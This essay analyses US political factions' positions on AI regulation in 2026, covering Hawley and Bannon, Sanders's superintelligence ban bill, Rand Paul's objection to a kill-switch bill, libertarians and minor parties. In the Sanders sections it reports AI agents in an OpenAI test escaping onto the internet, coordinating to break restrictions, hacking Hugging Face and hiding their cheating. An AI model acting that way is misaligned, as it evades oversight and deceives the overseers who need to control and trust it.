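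Sanders and Bannon both warned of potentially catastrophic risks and said AI companies had gained too much power. Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". He asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, and told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that oppose candidates who favor guardrails. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", but he wanted to deal with China first. He called on the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, which would mean denying China American chips and technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

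These proposals differ on whether China would agree to a limit. A treaty depends on China's agreement and on each side being able to check the other, whereas a quarantine is meant to slow China without its consent. The United States could combine the two by cutting off chip sales and then offering to restore them in return for a pause, but Bannon's demand for complete separation rules out that bargain.

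They also disagreed about who should act at home. Sanders wanted legislation. Bannon preferred that Trump use his executive powers because a law would be "enormously complicated and take a while" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Bannon is right that an order is faster, but many Republicans said Biden had exceeded his authority when he merely required reports by order. Forcing companies to get approval before each release would need an even broader reading of the law.

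Sanders supports an outright ban on superintelligence, while Bannon's letter in May asked for government approval of dangerous models, which implies that companies could still release those that officials consider safe. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) rightly describes the two men's proposals as far apart. Their alliance can show Congress that voters of both parties are worried, but it is less useful for drafting a bill.

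### Objections from other Republicans

Most of the other Republicans at Hawley's hearing were closer to Trump's position. Joni Ernst of Iowa accepted that people had fears about AI but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life.

Bannon's quarantine is the populists' most direct reply. If China cannot get American chips, the United States can take time to test its own models and still stay ahead. Hawley shares this approach and introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut off trade in AI technology with China. The administration moved partly in this direction in November 2026 by tightening chip restrictions, but it still licensed sales of Nvidia's H200. A quarantine would work only until Chinese companies could make comparable chips.

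The China objection is stronger against some proposals than others. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would add some weeks of paperwork and testing, or more if officials dragged out their requests. Approval before release could take much longer. A rule that only humans may drive trucks would have little effect on the race to build frontier models, but it would prevent American businesses from using some of what those models make possible.

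Other critics fear a larger government. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation, and notes that it provides no new money. The prediction is reasonable, because the bill requires the department to design a permanent system and to consider a new agency. The lack of money is a separate problem, because officials who cannot afford good testers would collect the companies' secrets without learning much from them.

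Hawley answers the general complaint by saying that if government doesn't set the rules, the companies will. In June 2026 he told his party to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and the party of workers, families and small towns, according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). His reply has force against people who assume that nobody holds power in an unregulated market. It is harder to reconcile with his warning in the op-ed that "a country governed by experts is not a republic", because his own bill relies on government experts who run classified tests. He can point out that the experts would report to Congress, whose elected members would decide what to do, but those members would depend heavily on evidence that voters could not see.

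### What the populists have won

The populist right has been better at blocking laws than at passing them. It helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and Hawley boasted two months later that "we killed it on the Senate floor". Republicans held 53 Senate seats at the time and Vice President Vance could break a tie, so four Republican defectors were enough to defeat the plan on a budget bill if every Democrat opposed it. Ordinary bills need 60 votes, so Democrats could block preemption on those without help from populists.

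None of the faction's main AI safety proposals had become law by December 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 in April, but in June Hawley complained that pressure was keeping it from a full Senate vote. The Risk Evaluation Act did worse, attracting no Republican cosponsors. AIP's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists only Blumenthal. DeSantis's proposals in Florida also failed. Hawley has had some direct effect on companies. He told Compact that after his hearing on chatbots, one major AI company voluntarily agreed to block minors from using them.

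The faction has had little visible success with Trump. In January 2026 a Daily Signal reporter told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention on AI and that three of them opposed the investors who wanted faster development (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Trump received the skeptics' request for mandatory approval in May and signed his order on testing 15 days later, but he kept the testing voluntary. Fear of hacking and pressure from Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles inside the administration explain his interest in testing better than Bannon's letter does.

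The populists' votes will matter more from January 2027, when Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Hawley could be one of them. Ashley Moody of Florida, who asked about incident reporting at Hawley's hearing, might be open to a modest measure. But overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators, and Hawley has not yet shown that he can persuade even one other Republican senator to support his main bill.

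## The progressive left: banning superintelligence and pausing development

Josh Hawley and other populists want officials to inspect powerful AI models before release, while Bernie Sanders wants to prohibit some models altogether. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has spent much of his career attacking concentrated wealth, and at first he treated AI mainly as a threat to workers. In October 2025 his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, more than half of all jobs in the country (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026).

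By March 2026 Sanders was also talking about human survival. In remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*, he said AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being, the environment "and even our very survival". In June he proposed a public fund that would pay Americans $1,000 a year, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

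Sen. Bernie Sanders's first concern in a statement on 3 September 2026 was that companies were losing control of their technology "with potentially cataclysmic results". His main evidence was OpenAI's test in July. According to his office, more than 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. One message read, "We should obey collective." Such messages are alarming but are weak evidence of what a model will do next. It is more worrying that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

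Sanders still warns about AI's effect on jobs and calls the companies' owners oligarchs. He argues for a ban partly because he believes such people should not decide humanity's future.

### The data-center moratorium

On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced his first bill to slow AI, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that the bill would halt the construction or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation" that expressly ends the halt. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack laws protecting workers and humanity from AI.

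Companies that dislike regulation now benefit when Congress does nothing. Under the bill's data-center moratorium, they could not expand their computing until Congress acted, so they would have a reason to lobby for a law. But the moratorium would also let 41 senators halt construction indefinitely by blocking every AI bill.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the plan with Sanders and was expected to introduce a matching House bill, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. She argued mostly from societal harms, listing surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills in remarks quoted in WRE News' *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction*. She also spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Harris used "existential"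 in a similar way in London in 2023, to describe harm that can ruin a person's life without ending the human race.

The bill's findings give more space to catastrophe. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The draft text in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also quotes a call by AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence, almost six months before Sanders proposed a ban himself.

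Opponents saw the bill as a threat to the workers Sanders wanted to protect. A column in Townhall (2026), a conservative website, said it would eliminate the jobs that AI investment creates. Electricians and builders would indeed lose work, though Sanders would answer that AI threatens far more jobs than construction provides.

A data-center moratorium is also a poor tool against catastrophic risk. Companies could keep training new models in their existing data centers, and the moratorium would deny new computing capacity to hospitals as well as to laboratories trying to build superintelligence. The bill better addresses Ocasio-Cortez's complaint about electric bills, because new data centers directly increase demand for power.

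### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill that would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

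That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover the model but California's law would not.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Blumenthal and Hawley proposed this kind of licensing in 2023.

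The department would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific and technical experts to advise it. It would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors compare the maximum prison sentence of 20 years to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The "corporate death penalty" usually means that the government dissolves the company.

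The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the government would use export controls to hold back countries that refused to join.

Whether the condition for ending the pause is met would depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the department's secretary. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked regulation could fill the department with allies and end the pause with weak rules. The sponsors could reduce both risks by setting deadlines and requiring the rules to meet minimum standards.

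### Would the strongest models of 2026 be illegal?

The bill gives two definitions of superintelligence, one based on how a system compares with people and the other on whether it could overpower them.

The threshold for comparing AI with human performance seems to have risen during September. The sponsors' first summary, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the bill introduced on 23 September covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability.

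The change could decide whether companies may keep selling their current models. Suppose officials test a model against specialists on 100 mental tasks, and it does better on 40, ties on 25 and does worse on 35. It would probably count as superintelligence under the first wording, because it matches or exceeds the specialists on 65 tasks, but it would not count under the second, because it exceeds them on only 40. Compared with average adults, the same model might do better on 80 tasks and count under both. Whom officials compare the model with can therefore matter more than whether the wording is "match" or "exceed".

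| System | "Match or exceed" across a broad range of tasks | Beats people at most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest general models of late 2026, compared with average adults | Very likely covered | Probably covered |
| The same models, compared with leading specialists | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |
| A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins | Not covered | Not covered |
| A thousand agents that outperform people only as a team | Covered if the team is one system | Covered if the team is one system and wins at most tasks |

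These verdicts are rough because the best models are uneven. They outperform nearly everyone at mathematics and many programming tasks, but they still make confident mistakes and often need a person to guide them through long projects.

The phrase "easily be modified" is also hard to apply, because a model that falls short when it answers at once may do much better with more time, better tools or a little extra training. Biden's 2023 order used similar words, but a developer that misjudged them risked only a dispute about paperwork. Here a mistake could lead to prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

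The definition's power clause covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example. A broad reading could include a model that is merely very good at hacking federal networks, but a narrow one may be impossible to apply in time, because no one can safely test whether a model is able to take over the world.

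Officials would have to look for warning signs instead. Casar pointed to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes systems with these traits as banned, while Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had already tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios. The company would have to give up the model if deception triggers a ban, but could keep it if deception triggers only repairs and the department is satisfied with them.

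The new department, advised by its board, would first decide whether a system met the definition. If prosecutors charged a developer with a crime, a jury would have to agree. A published set of tests, with a named group of people to compare the system against, would make both decisions much fairer.

### The argument for a ban

Sanders and Casar's statements add up to the following argument:

1. The companies do not fully understand their most advanced systems and cannot reliably control them.
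2. A system more capable than people would be harder to control, and losing control of it could kill or disempower everyone.
3. Profit and competition will keep the companies from stopping on their own, whatever they have promised.
4. A few rich owners have no right to impose such a risk on everyone else.
5. Congress should therefore ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until regulators can judge which systems are safe.

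The incidents of summer 2026 support the first premise well but the second less directly, because agents that escape a test are still far from overpowering humanity. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying in December that if the experts' fears proved misplaced, "I would rather be safe than sorry." He needs to show only that the risk of catastrophe outweighs the drawbacks of a ban, even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

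These premises support a temporary pause more strongly than a permanent ban, because the first two would no longer hold if researchers learned to control superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio's statement allows for this: it calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Sanders' bill has no such condition, although a later Congress could repeal it.

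### Lost benefits

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors technological growth, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake". In a statement published by ITIF (2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too looked forward to medical breakthroughs. Companies could keep developing models below the threshold, so many useful tools would remain available. But the pause would also stop development of medical models above the threshold, and nobody knows how many discoveries require models that large.

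Whether a ban would save lives overall depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. For a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and a ban delays this by ten years. The delay would result in 10 million deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would result in about 8 billion. The ban would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points. If the ban lasted a century, it would result in 100 million deaths and would have to lower the chance by more than 1.25 points.

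If other countries continue development and an American ban removes only a tenth of the danger, the original risk would have to be above 1.25% to justify the ten-year ban and above 12.5% to justify the century-long one. On these invented figures, someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% should favor the shorter ban but might still reject the longer one. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting their lives would greatly strengthen the case for caution.

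### China

The Texas Association of Business said in *Fear is not a policy framework* (2026) that the data-center moratorium "hands the future to China". The objection is stronger against a development pause, which would stop American companies from building better models while their Chinese competitors continued.

The effect of a pause would depend heavily on how long the new department took to write its rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau took two and a half years, until January 2013, to issue its main mortgage rules. If American laboratories were nine months ahead and paused for only two years, Chinese laboratories that kept working could be 15 months ahead by the end of the pause.

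Sanders wants to bring China into the ban. He has urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, and the bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy. But the domestic pause would begin before any agreement. That could persuade Beijing that Washington was serious, or it could let Beijing wait while America slowed down. Casar acknowledged that some people opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that other industries do not regulate themselves through voluntary promises, which is a good argument for a law but does not address what China would do.

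Amodei has said he would be open to a verifiable pause that was "truly global" and included China, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He thinks such a pause is unlikely and would rather have democracies slow their own development while chip controls and better laboratory security hold China back. His plan protects America's lead better than an immediate pause would, but it lets companies continue toward the systems Sanders considers too dangerous to build.

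### Enforcement and the new department

Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance and a former Walmart executive, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for a federally mandated pause. She expected narrower limits through product liability and export controls. Her doubt would be a strong objection to a pause by executive order, but it is a weaker one to this bill, which would create the mechanism. Companies would certainly challenge the law in court.

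Violations of a ban on superintelligence would be hard to find. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can trace, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation. A company could also make a smaller model more capable after training. It could copy a banned model's weights to a server abroad in minutes, so an order to destroy a superintelligence would work only if officials found every copy.

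The Trump administration opposes a separate AI regulator on principle. Forkast reports that G20 members endorsed principles in early September advising governments to use existing regulators instead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said policymakers should not treat every new technology "as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". That is sensible for many uses of AI, since the Food and Drug Administration can review an AI medical device. But Sanders and Casar have identified a real gap, because no existing agency has the job of preventing a company from losing control of a general-purpose model.

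### Endorsements and doubts on the left

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. According to the Associated Press, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called "an existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is hard to attribute to ignorance of the technology or a wish to protect their employers' profits, though it does not show how many of their colleagues agree.

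Others who fear advanced AI withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, said Washington too often presents a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. It would be unfair to describe this bill as a total ban, because people could still use and develop many kinds of AI. But the bill would be much more intrusive than the testing and reporting rules that most of its critics accept.

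Some critics who share Sanders' distrust of the companies object to the warnings themselves. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors answered the 2023 pause letter by accusing its supporters of spreading "AI hype". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom, like promises of utopia, make the companies' products seem more powerful than they are. On this view, a senator who warns of superintelligence repeats the companies' sales pitch and draws attention away from low pay, surveillance and bias.

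Sanders is vulnerable to part of this criticism. The findings in his data-center bill treat Musk and Amodei as authorities on what AI will do, though both have reasons to impress investors. The first summary of the superintelligence bill does not mention wages, discrimination or deepfakes. His June proposal also fits awkwardly with the ban, because a public fund that owned AI stock would lose money if Congress outlawed what could become the companies' most valuable product.

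The criticism explains the events at OpenAI less well. A company gains little from admitting that its agents hacked another firm and that it took almost two weeks to notice. A pause would also hurt the companies now, whatever they hope to gain from talk of superintelligence. Progressives can reasonably disagree about which danger deserves more of their time, but a danger can be real even if companies use it for marketing.

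### A national emergency that only a president can declare

Before the midterm elections, Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Afterwards, he treated the results as support for his position. On 2 December 2026, he told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency" and asked Congress to act immediately. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi 2026) describes the speech as part of a 2028 election strategy centered on human survival.

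The declaration had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. A presidential declaration would also be a poor substitute for the bill, because it would let the president use emergency powers in existing laws, and Congress did not write those laws to stop companies from training AI models.

Sanders said that officials would investigate a toy maker whose product injured children and close a restaurant whose food made customers sick, but that Congress lets AI companies develop a product that could wipe out humanity "without even the most basic safeguards". The comparison supports safety rules and inspections, since governments inspect restaurants without waiting for customers to fall ill. It supports a permanent ban less well, because officials usually let a restaurant reopen once it has fixed the problem.

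His other evidence was mixed. He said that recent outages in banking, air travel and email might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns, but the administration denied that they were coordinated cyberattacks. He also cited voters' approval of 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, which he called "an unmistakable message". Those votes show that many people do not want data centers near them, but a voter could support such a measure out of worry about noise or electric bills, without having thought about superintelligence.

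The bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next Senate, whose Democratic majority will include Michigan's Abdul El-Sayed, who has backed similar proposals. Sanders is also due to chair the committee on health, education and labor, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs. To get a vote on the ban, he will probably have to persuade the new chair of the Commerce Committee.

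## Libertarians, minor parties and independent candidates

Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley disagree with most of their colleagues on AI, but each caucuses with one of the two main parties and can use Senate committees. Politicians with less party support rarely pass bills. A single senator can still stop a bill that its sponsor wants to pass quickly, as Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican with libertarian views, did on 16 September 2026.

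### Rand Paul and the kill switch

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The companies, not federal officials, would decide when to use it. Kennedy feared that a model able to improve itself might escape human control.

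Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology first. He asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" The next day he told reporters that imposing rules on a whole industry in a single day would be "crazy", as WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports.

As Kennedy described the bill, the duty would fall on the company selling the model, so doctors would not have to build anything. But many products run on the same few models. If a developer switched off a model that checked prescriptions in a thousand hospitals, every one of those hospitals would lose the tool. Lawmakers could require backups or let developers shut down individual copies. They would need hearings to work out such details, which supports Paul's complaint about haste.

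Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. He therefore treats catastrophic risk as worth investigating, but not yet as a reason for a mandate. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. He could still try to move the bill through a committee, but he told Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" for action.

Paul has warned for longer about what government might do with AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023 he accused officials of spending taxpayers' money to "surveil and censor your protected speech", according to WUKY's *Sen. Paul issues dire warning about government use of artificial intelligence* (2023). Two months later he opposed a bill to put a chief AI officer in each federal agency. According to The Washington Times (2023), he predicted that these jobs would go to people who approve of taking down lawful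 speech, but the committee approved the bill. Federal agencies can misuse AI without such an officer, however, and an official responsible for AI at least gives Congress someone to question.

### Thomas Massie's distrust of Congress

Representative Thomas Massie, another Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress can regulate AI companies at all. Dario Amodei had written that the coming months would be an intense time for AI legislation and that he would push for strong guardrails. Massie, who leaves the House in January 2027, replied that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek.

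Massie's main concern is therefore regulatory capture, and he wants "a president and cabinet secretaries" to end it. This is an unusual position for a libertarian because it relies on executive power. It may not end regulatory capture, since companies can also give money to presidential campaigns, and a later president can revoke an earlier one's orders. Massie did not say what his preferred president should require of AI developers.

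### Opposing both licensing and preemption

Libertarians usually hold that people may do anything that does not violate the rights of others. A licensing law makes developers who have harmed nobody wait for permission, which officials could refuse to newcomers or critics. Many libertarians also believe power is safer when many governments share it. A business can leave a state with bad laws more easily than it can leave the country, and a Congress that can cancel state rules can also replace them with its own.

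Paul acted on the second belief in June 2025, when he joined the Republicans opposing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). The New American's *Ban on AI State Regulation Removed From Big Beautiful Bill* lists Massie among the moratorium's opponents in Congress. Both men could take this position without giving up their dislike of regulation, because a politician can oppose a state's AI law and still think the state's voters should decide whether to keep it.

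The two beliefs give the same answer on a federal license but conflict on other proposals:

| Proposal | Must developers get permission? | Does Washington gain power? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal license | Yes | Yes |
| State license | Yes | No |
| State-law moratorium | No | Yes |
| No AI law at either level | No | No |

From January 2027, libertarians will face the question of whether Congress should cancel New York's disclosure-statement rule, which resembles a license. Canceling it would free developers at the expense of New York's self-government, but keeping Congress out would mean tolerating the rule until New Yorkers repeal it.

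Other advocates of small government have put freedom from regulation first. Grover Norquist, president of Americans for Tax Reform, supported the state-law moratorium because AI crosses state lines and he wanted to end "patchwork regulation". An article by Kevin Frazier in the libertarian magazine Reason called the moratorium "the Smart Move" (cited in a report on preemption by Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2025). R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* describes it as a ban on enforcing state and local laws that specifically target AI. On that reading, general laws against fraud or negligence would still have applied, which makes the proposal easier for a libertarian to accept.

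Three days after the Senate voted to drop the plan, a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (2025), called the decision a mistake and said that few issues divide Republicans more than whether the federal government should dictate rules to the states.

Libertarians could ask courts to strike down state laws that violate a constitutional right, such as free speech, and otherwise leave the states alone. This would limit federal power but probably leave many reporting duties in place. AI companies are also less able than most businesses to escape a bad state law by moving. A barber who moves from California to Nevada no longer has to follow California's barbering rules, but an AI company that moves its headquarters will still want Californian customers and so may still have to follow California's laws.

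Libertarians on both sides of the preemption dispute can oppose Sanders's ban on superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would punish developers now for what later systems might do, because its sponsors say AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. This objection is weaker if those traits are only warning signs.

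### The Libertarian Party

The national Libertarian Party defends each person's right to engage in any activity that is "peaceful and honest", a principle that would rule out licensing for most AI work. But libertarians generally allow government to stop one person from harming another, so they can disagree about whether it should stop a well-meaning developer whose frontier model has a small chance of helping someone make a weapon that causes very great harm.

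Some local and state affiliates have been more specific. The *LP SCC Resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Libertarian Party of Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley, defends inventors' right to create and sell new products. It acknowledges concerns about truth, bias and privacy, but says that some politicians have used them as "justifications to regulate". The platform of the Libertarian Party of Minnesota has headings on employment and licensing and on nullification and subsidiarity. Nullification is the claim that a state may refuse to apply a federal law it considers unconstitutional, and subsidiarity means leaving decisions to the most local body able to make them. A party with both commitments could face the conflict over New York's rule within its own platform.

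### Andrew Yang and the Forward Party

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, focused his 2020 campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination on job loss. He warned that automation would displace millions of workers, starting with truck drivers (Ghosh, 2026, *Is Andrew Yang Running for President?*). Yang wanted the federal government to pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month, a form of universal basic income.

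In March 2023 Yang signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter raised concerns about both automating away all jobs and losing control of civilization, so signing it was consistent with his earlier concern about jobs. But it committed him to a stronger remedy than basic income, since a pause would delay the technology itself rather than help workers after AI has displaced them.

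Yang has since worried more about office workers than truck drivers. In February 2026 he warned that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 18 months (Fore 2026, *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose*). WRTV's *Andrew Yang predicts AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs* reports his explanation that investors reward companies for cutting staff and punish those that keep them. A manager who wanted to keep staff would then be in much the same position as an AI laboratory that wanted to slow down while its rivals raced ahead.

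In March 2026 Yang proposed that the government stop taxing labor and tax AI instead. He argued that taxes on wages make a worker more expensive than software that does the same job, so the government in effect subsidizes automation. The new tax would have to raise a great deal of money. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). Most of that came from work, and some from investments. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 240 million adult citizens would take another $2.9 trillion a year. An AI tax could raise such sums only if AI had already taken over a very large part of the economy.

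Yang co-founded the Forward Party, which focuses mainly on political reform, according to a Chronogram profile of him. He has discussed the dangers of an unchecked AI industry with the researcher Gary Marcus on the party's podcast, Independent Voter News reports, but his AI proposals are his own, not the party's.

### The Green Party

Greens have focused on data centers. In *EcoAction Says No to Data Centers*, the Green Party of the United States' EcoAction Committee supports a ban on new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. A 20-megawatt center running constantly uses about 175,000 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 17,000 average American homes. The committee's objections are mainly about water and fossil fuels, but it also expects AI to cause job losses, social instability and economic concentration.

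State Green parties differ in how far they would restrict data centers. The Maryland Green Party wants to ban new ones in the state, and its 2026 candidates for governor and lieutenant governor, Andy Ellis and Owen Silverman Andrews, made the issue part of their campaign. In *GPCA Opposes Hyperscale Data Centers*, the Green Party of California asks for a one-year halt to building or expanding the largest data centers and an end to state tax credits for them. It points to a $10 billion project in Imperial County, within a mile of several schools, that would use twice as much electricity as the whole county did in 2024.

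These demands make sense for people who mainly fear pollution and higher demand for power and water, because state and local officials already decide what companies may build. A Kansas Green Party resolution also lists plagiarism, misinformation, biased algorithms and the use of AI in warfare and surveillance. The demands would do less about these dangers, because a company could cause all of them from a data center in another state. The Kansas party also banned generative AI from its own official media, a rule it can enforce.

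### Zoltan Istvan and the Transhumanist Party

Zoltan Istvan, who founded the Transhumanist Party and ran for president in 2016, was among the first presidential candidates to list AI as a threat to human survival. His campaign platform called for government policies against existential risks, including AI, plagues, asteroids and nuclear war. It also proposed preparing to give rights to conscious robots and making government smaller.

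Istvan did not expect regulation to be enough. OnTheIssues' *Zoltan Istvan on Technology* quotes his warning that programmers would still be able to release autonomous AIs "into the wild". Any law that depends on developers obeying it has this weakness, but a law that stops most careless releases still lowers the risk.

Istvan has since run under several parties. The encyclopedia article *Zoltan Istvan* reports that he received 14,462 votes for governor of California in 2018 and 0.07 percent of the vote for declared candidates in the 2020 Republican presidential primaries. In May 2025 he entered the next race for governor as a Democrat but withdrew before the primary. His program by then focused mostly on sharing the benefits of AI. He promised a basic income and a free or leased humanoid robot for every California household within four years. At an assumed $20,000 each, robots for about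 13 million households would cost $260 billion, most of a year's state budget. He also told BeInCrypto that companies that replace workers with robots should help support those workers, perhaps with cash or shares.

### Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s 2024 campaign

AI was a minor subject for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who ran for president as an independent in 2024. Citizen Portal's *AI's Dual Threat* (2024), a summary of a June campaign event, lists AI with the national debt and chronic disease as a pressing issue, and its title presents a choice between freedom and enslavement. An AI system wrote the summary and attributed the remarks to "one speaker", so the summary is weak evidence of Kennedy's opinion.

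Kennedy promised more broadly to free government agencies from the control of big corporations, according to Ballotpedia's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presidential campaign, 2024*. Someone who applied that promise to AI would distrust an arrangement that lets companies choose their own auditors. Kennedy left the race on 23 August 2024 and endorsed Trump. He then became health secretary in Trump's administration, which later negotiated an arrangement of this kind.

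### Similar ideas in the major parties

Several of these proposals resemble ones that major-party politicians made later, though there is no documented link between them. Sanders's June 2026 plan to pay Americans $1,000 a year from a fund of AI stock is similar to Yang's basic income but would pay one-twelfth as much. Istvan's campaign says he promoted basic income long before Yang did, though President Nixon had already proposed a guaranteed minimum income for families in 1969. Hawley shares Yang's worry about truck drivers but rejects his remedy and would instead reserve the driving for humans.

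The Greens and Sanders both want to stop companies from building data centers, but for different reasons. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office. Solar power and water recycling would address many of the Greens' complaints, but not Sanders's fears about what companies might train in the centers.

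Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a counterpart to Paul's committee, a joint House-Senate committee on AI safety modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. If the joint committee held thorough hearings in 2027, Paul would find it harder to block a bill like Kennedy's by arguing that Congress had not studied the subject.

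## AI companies, regulatory capture and election money

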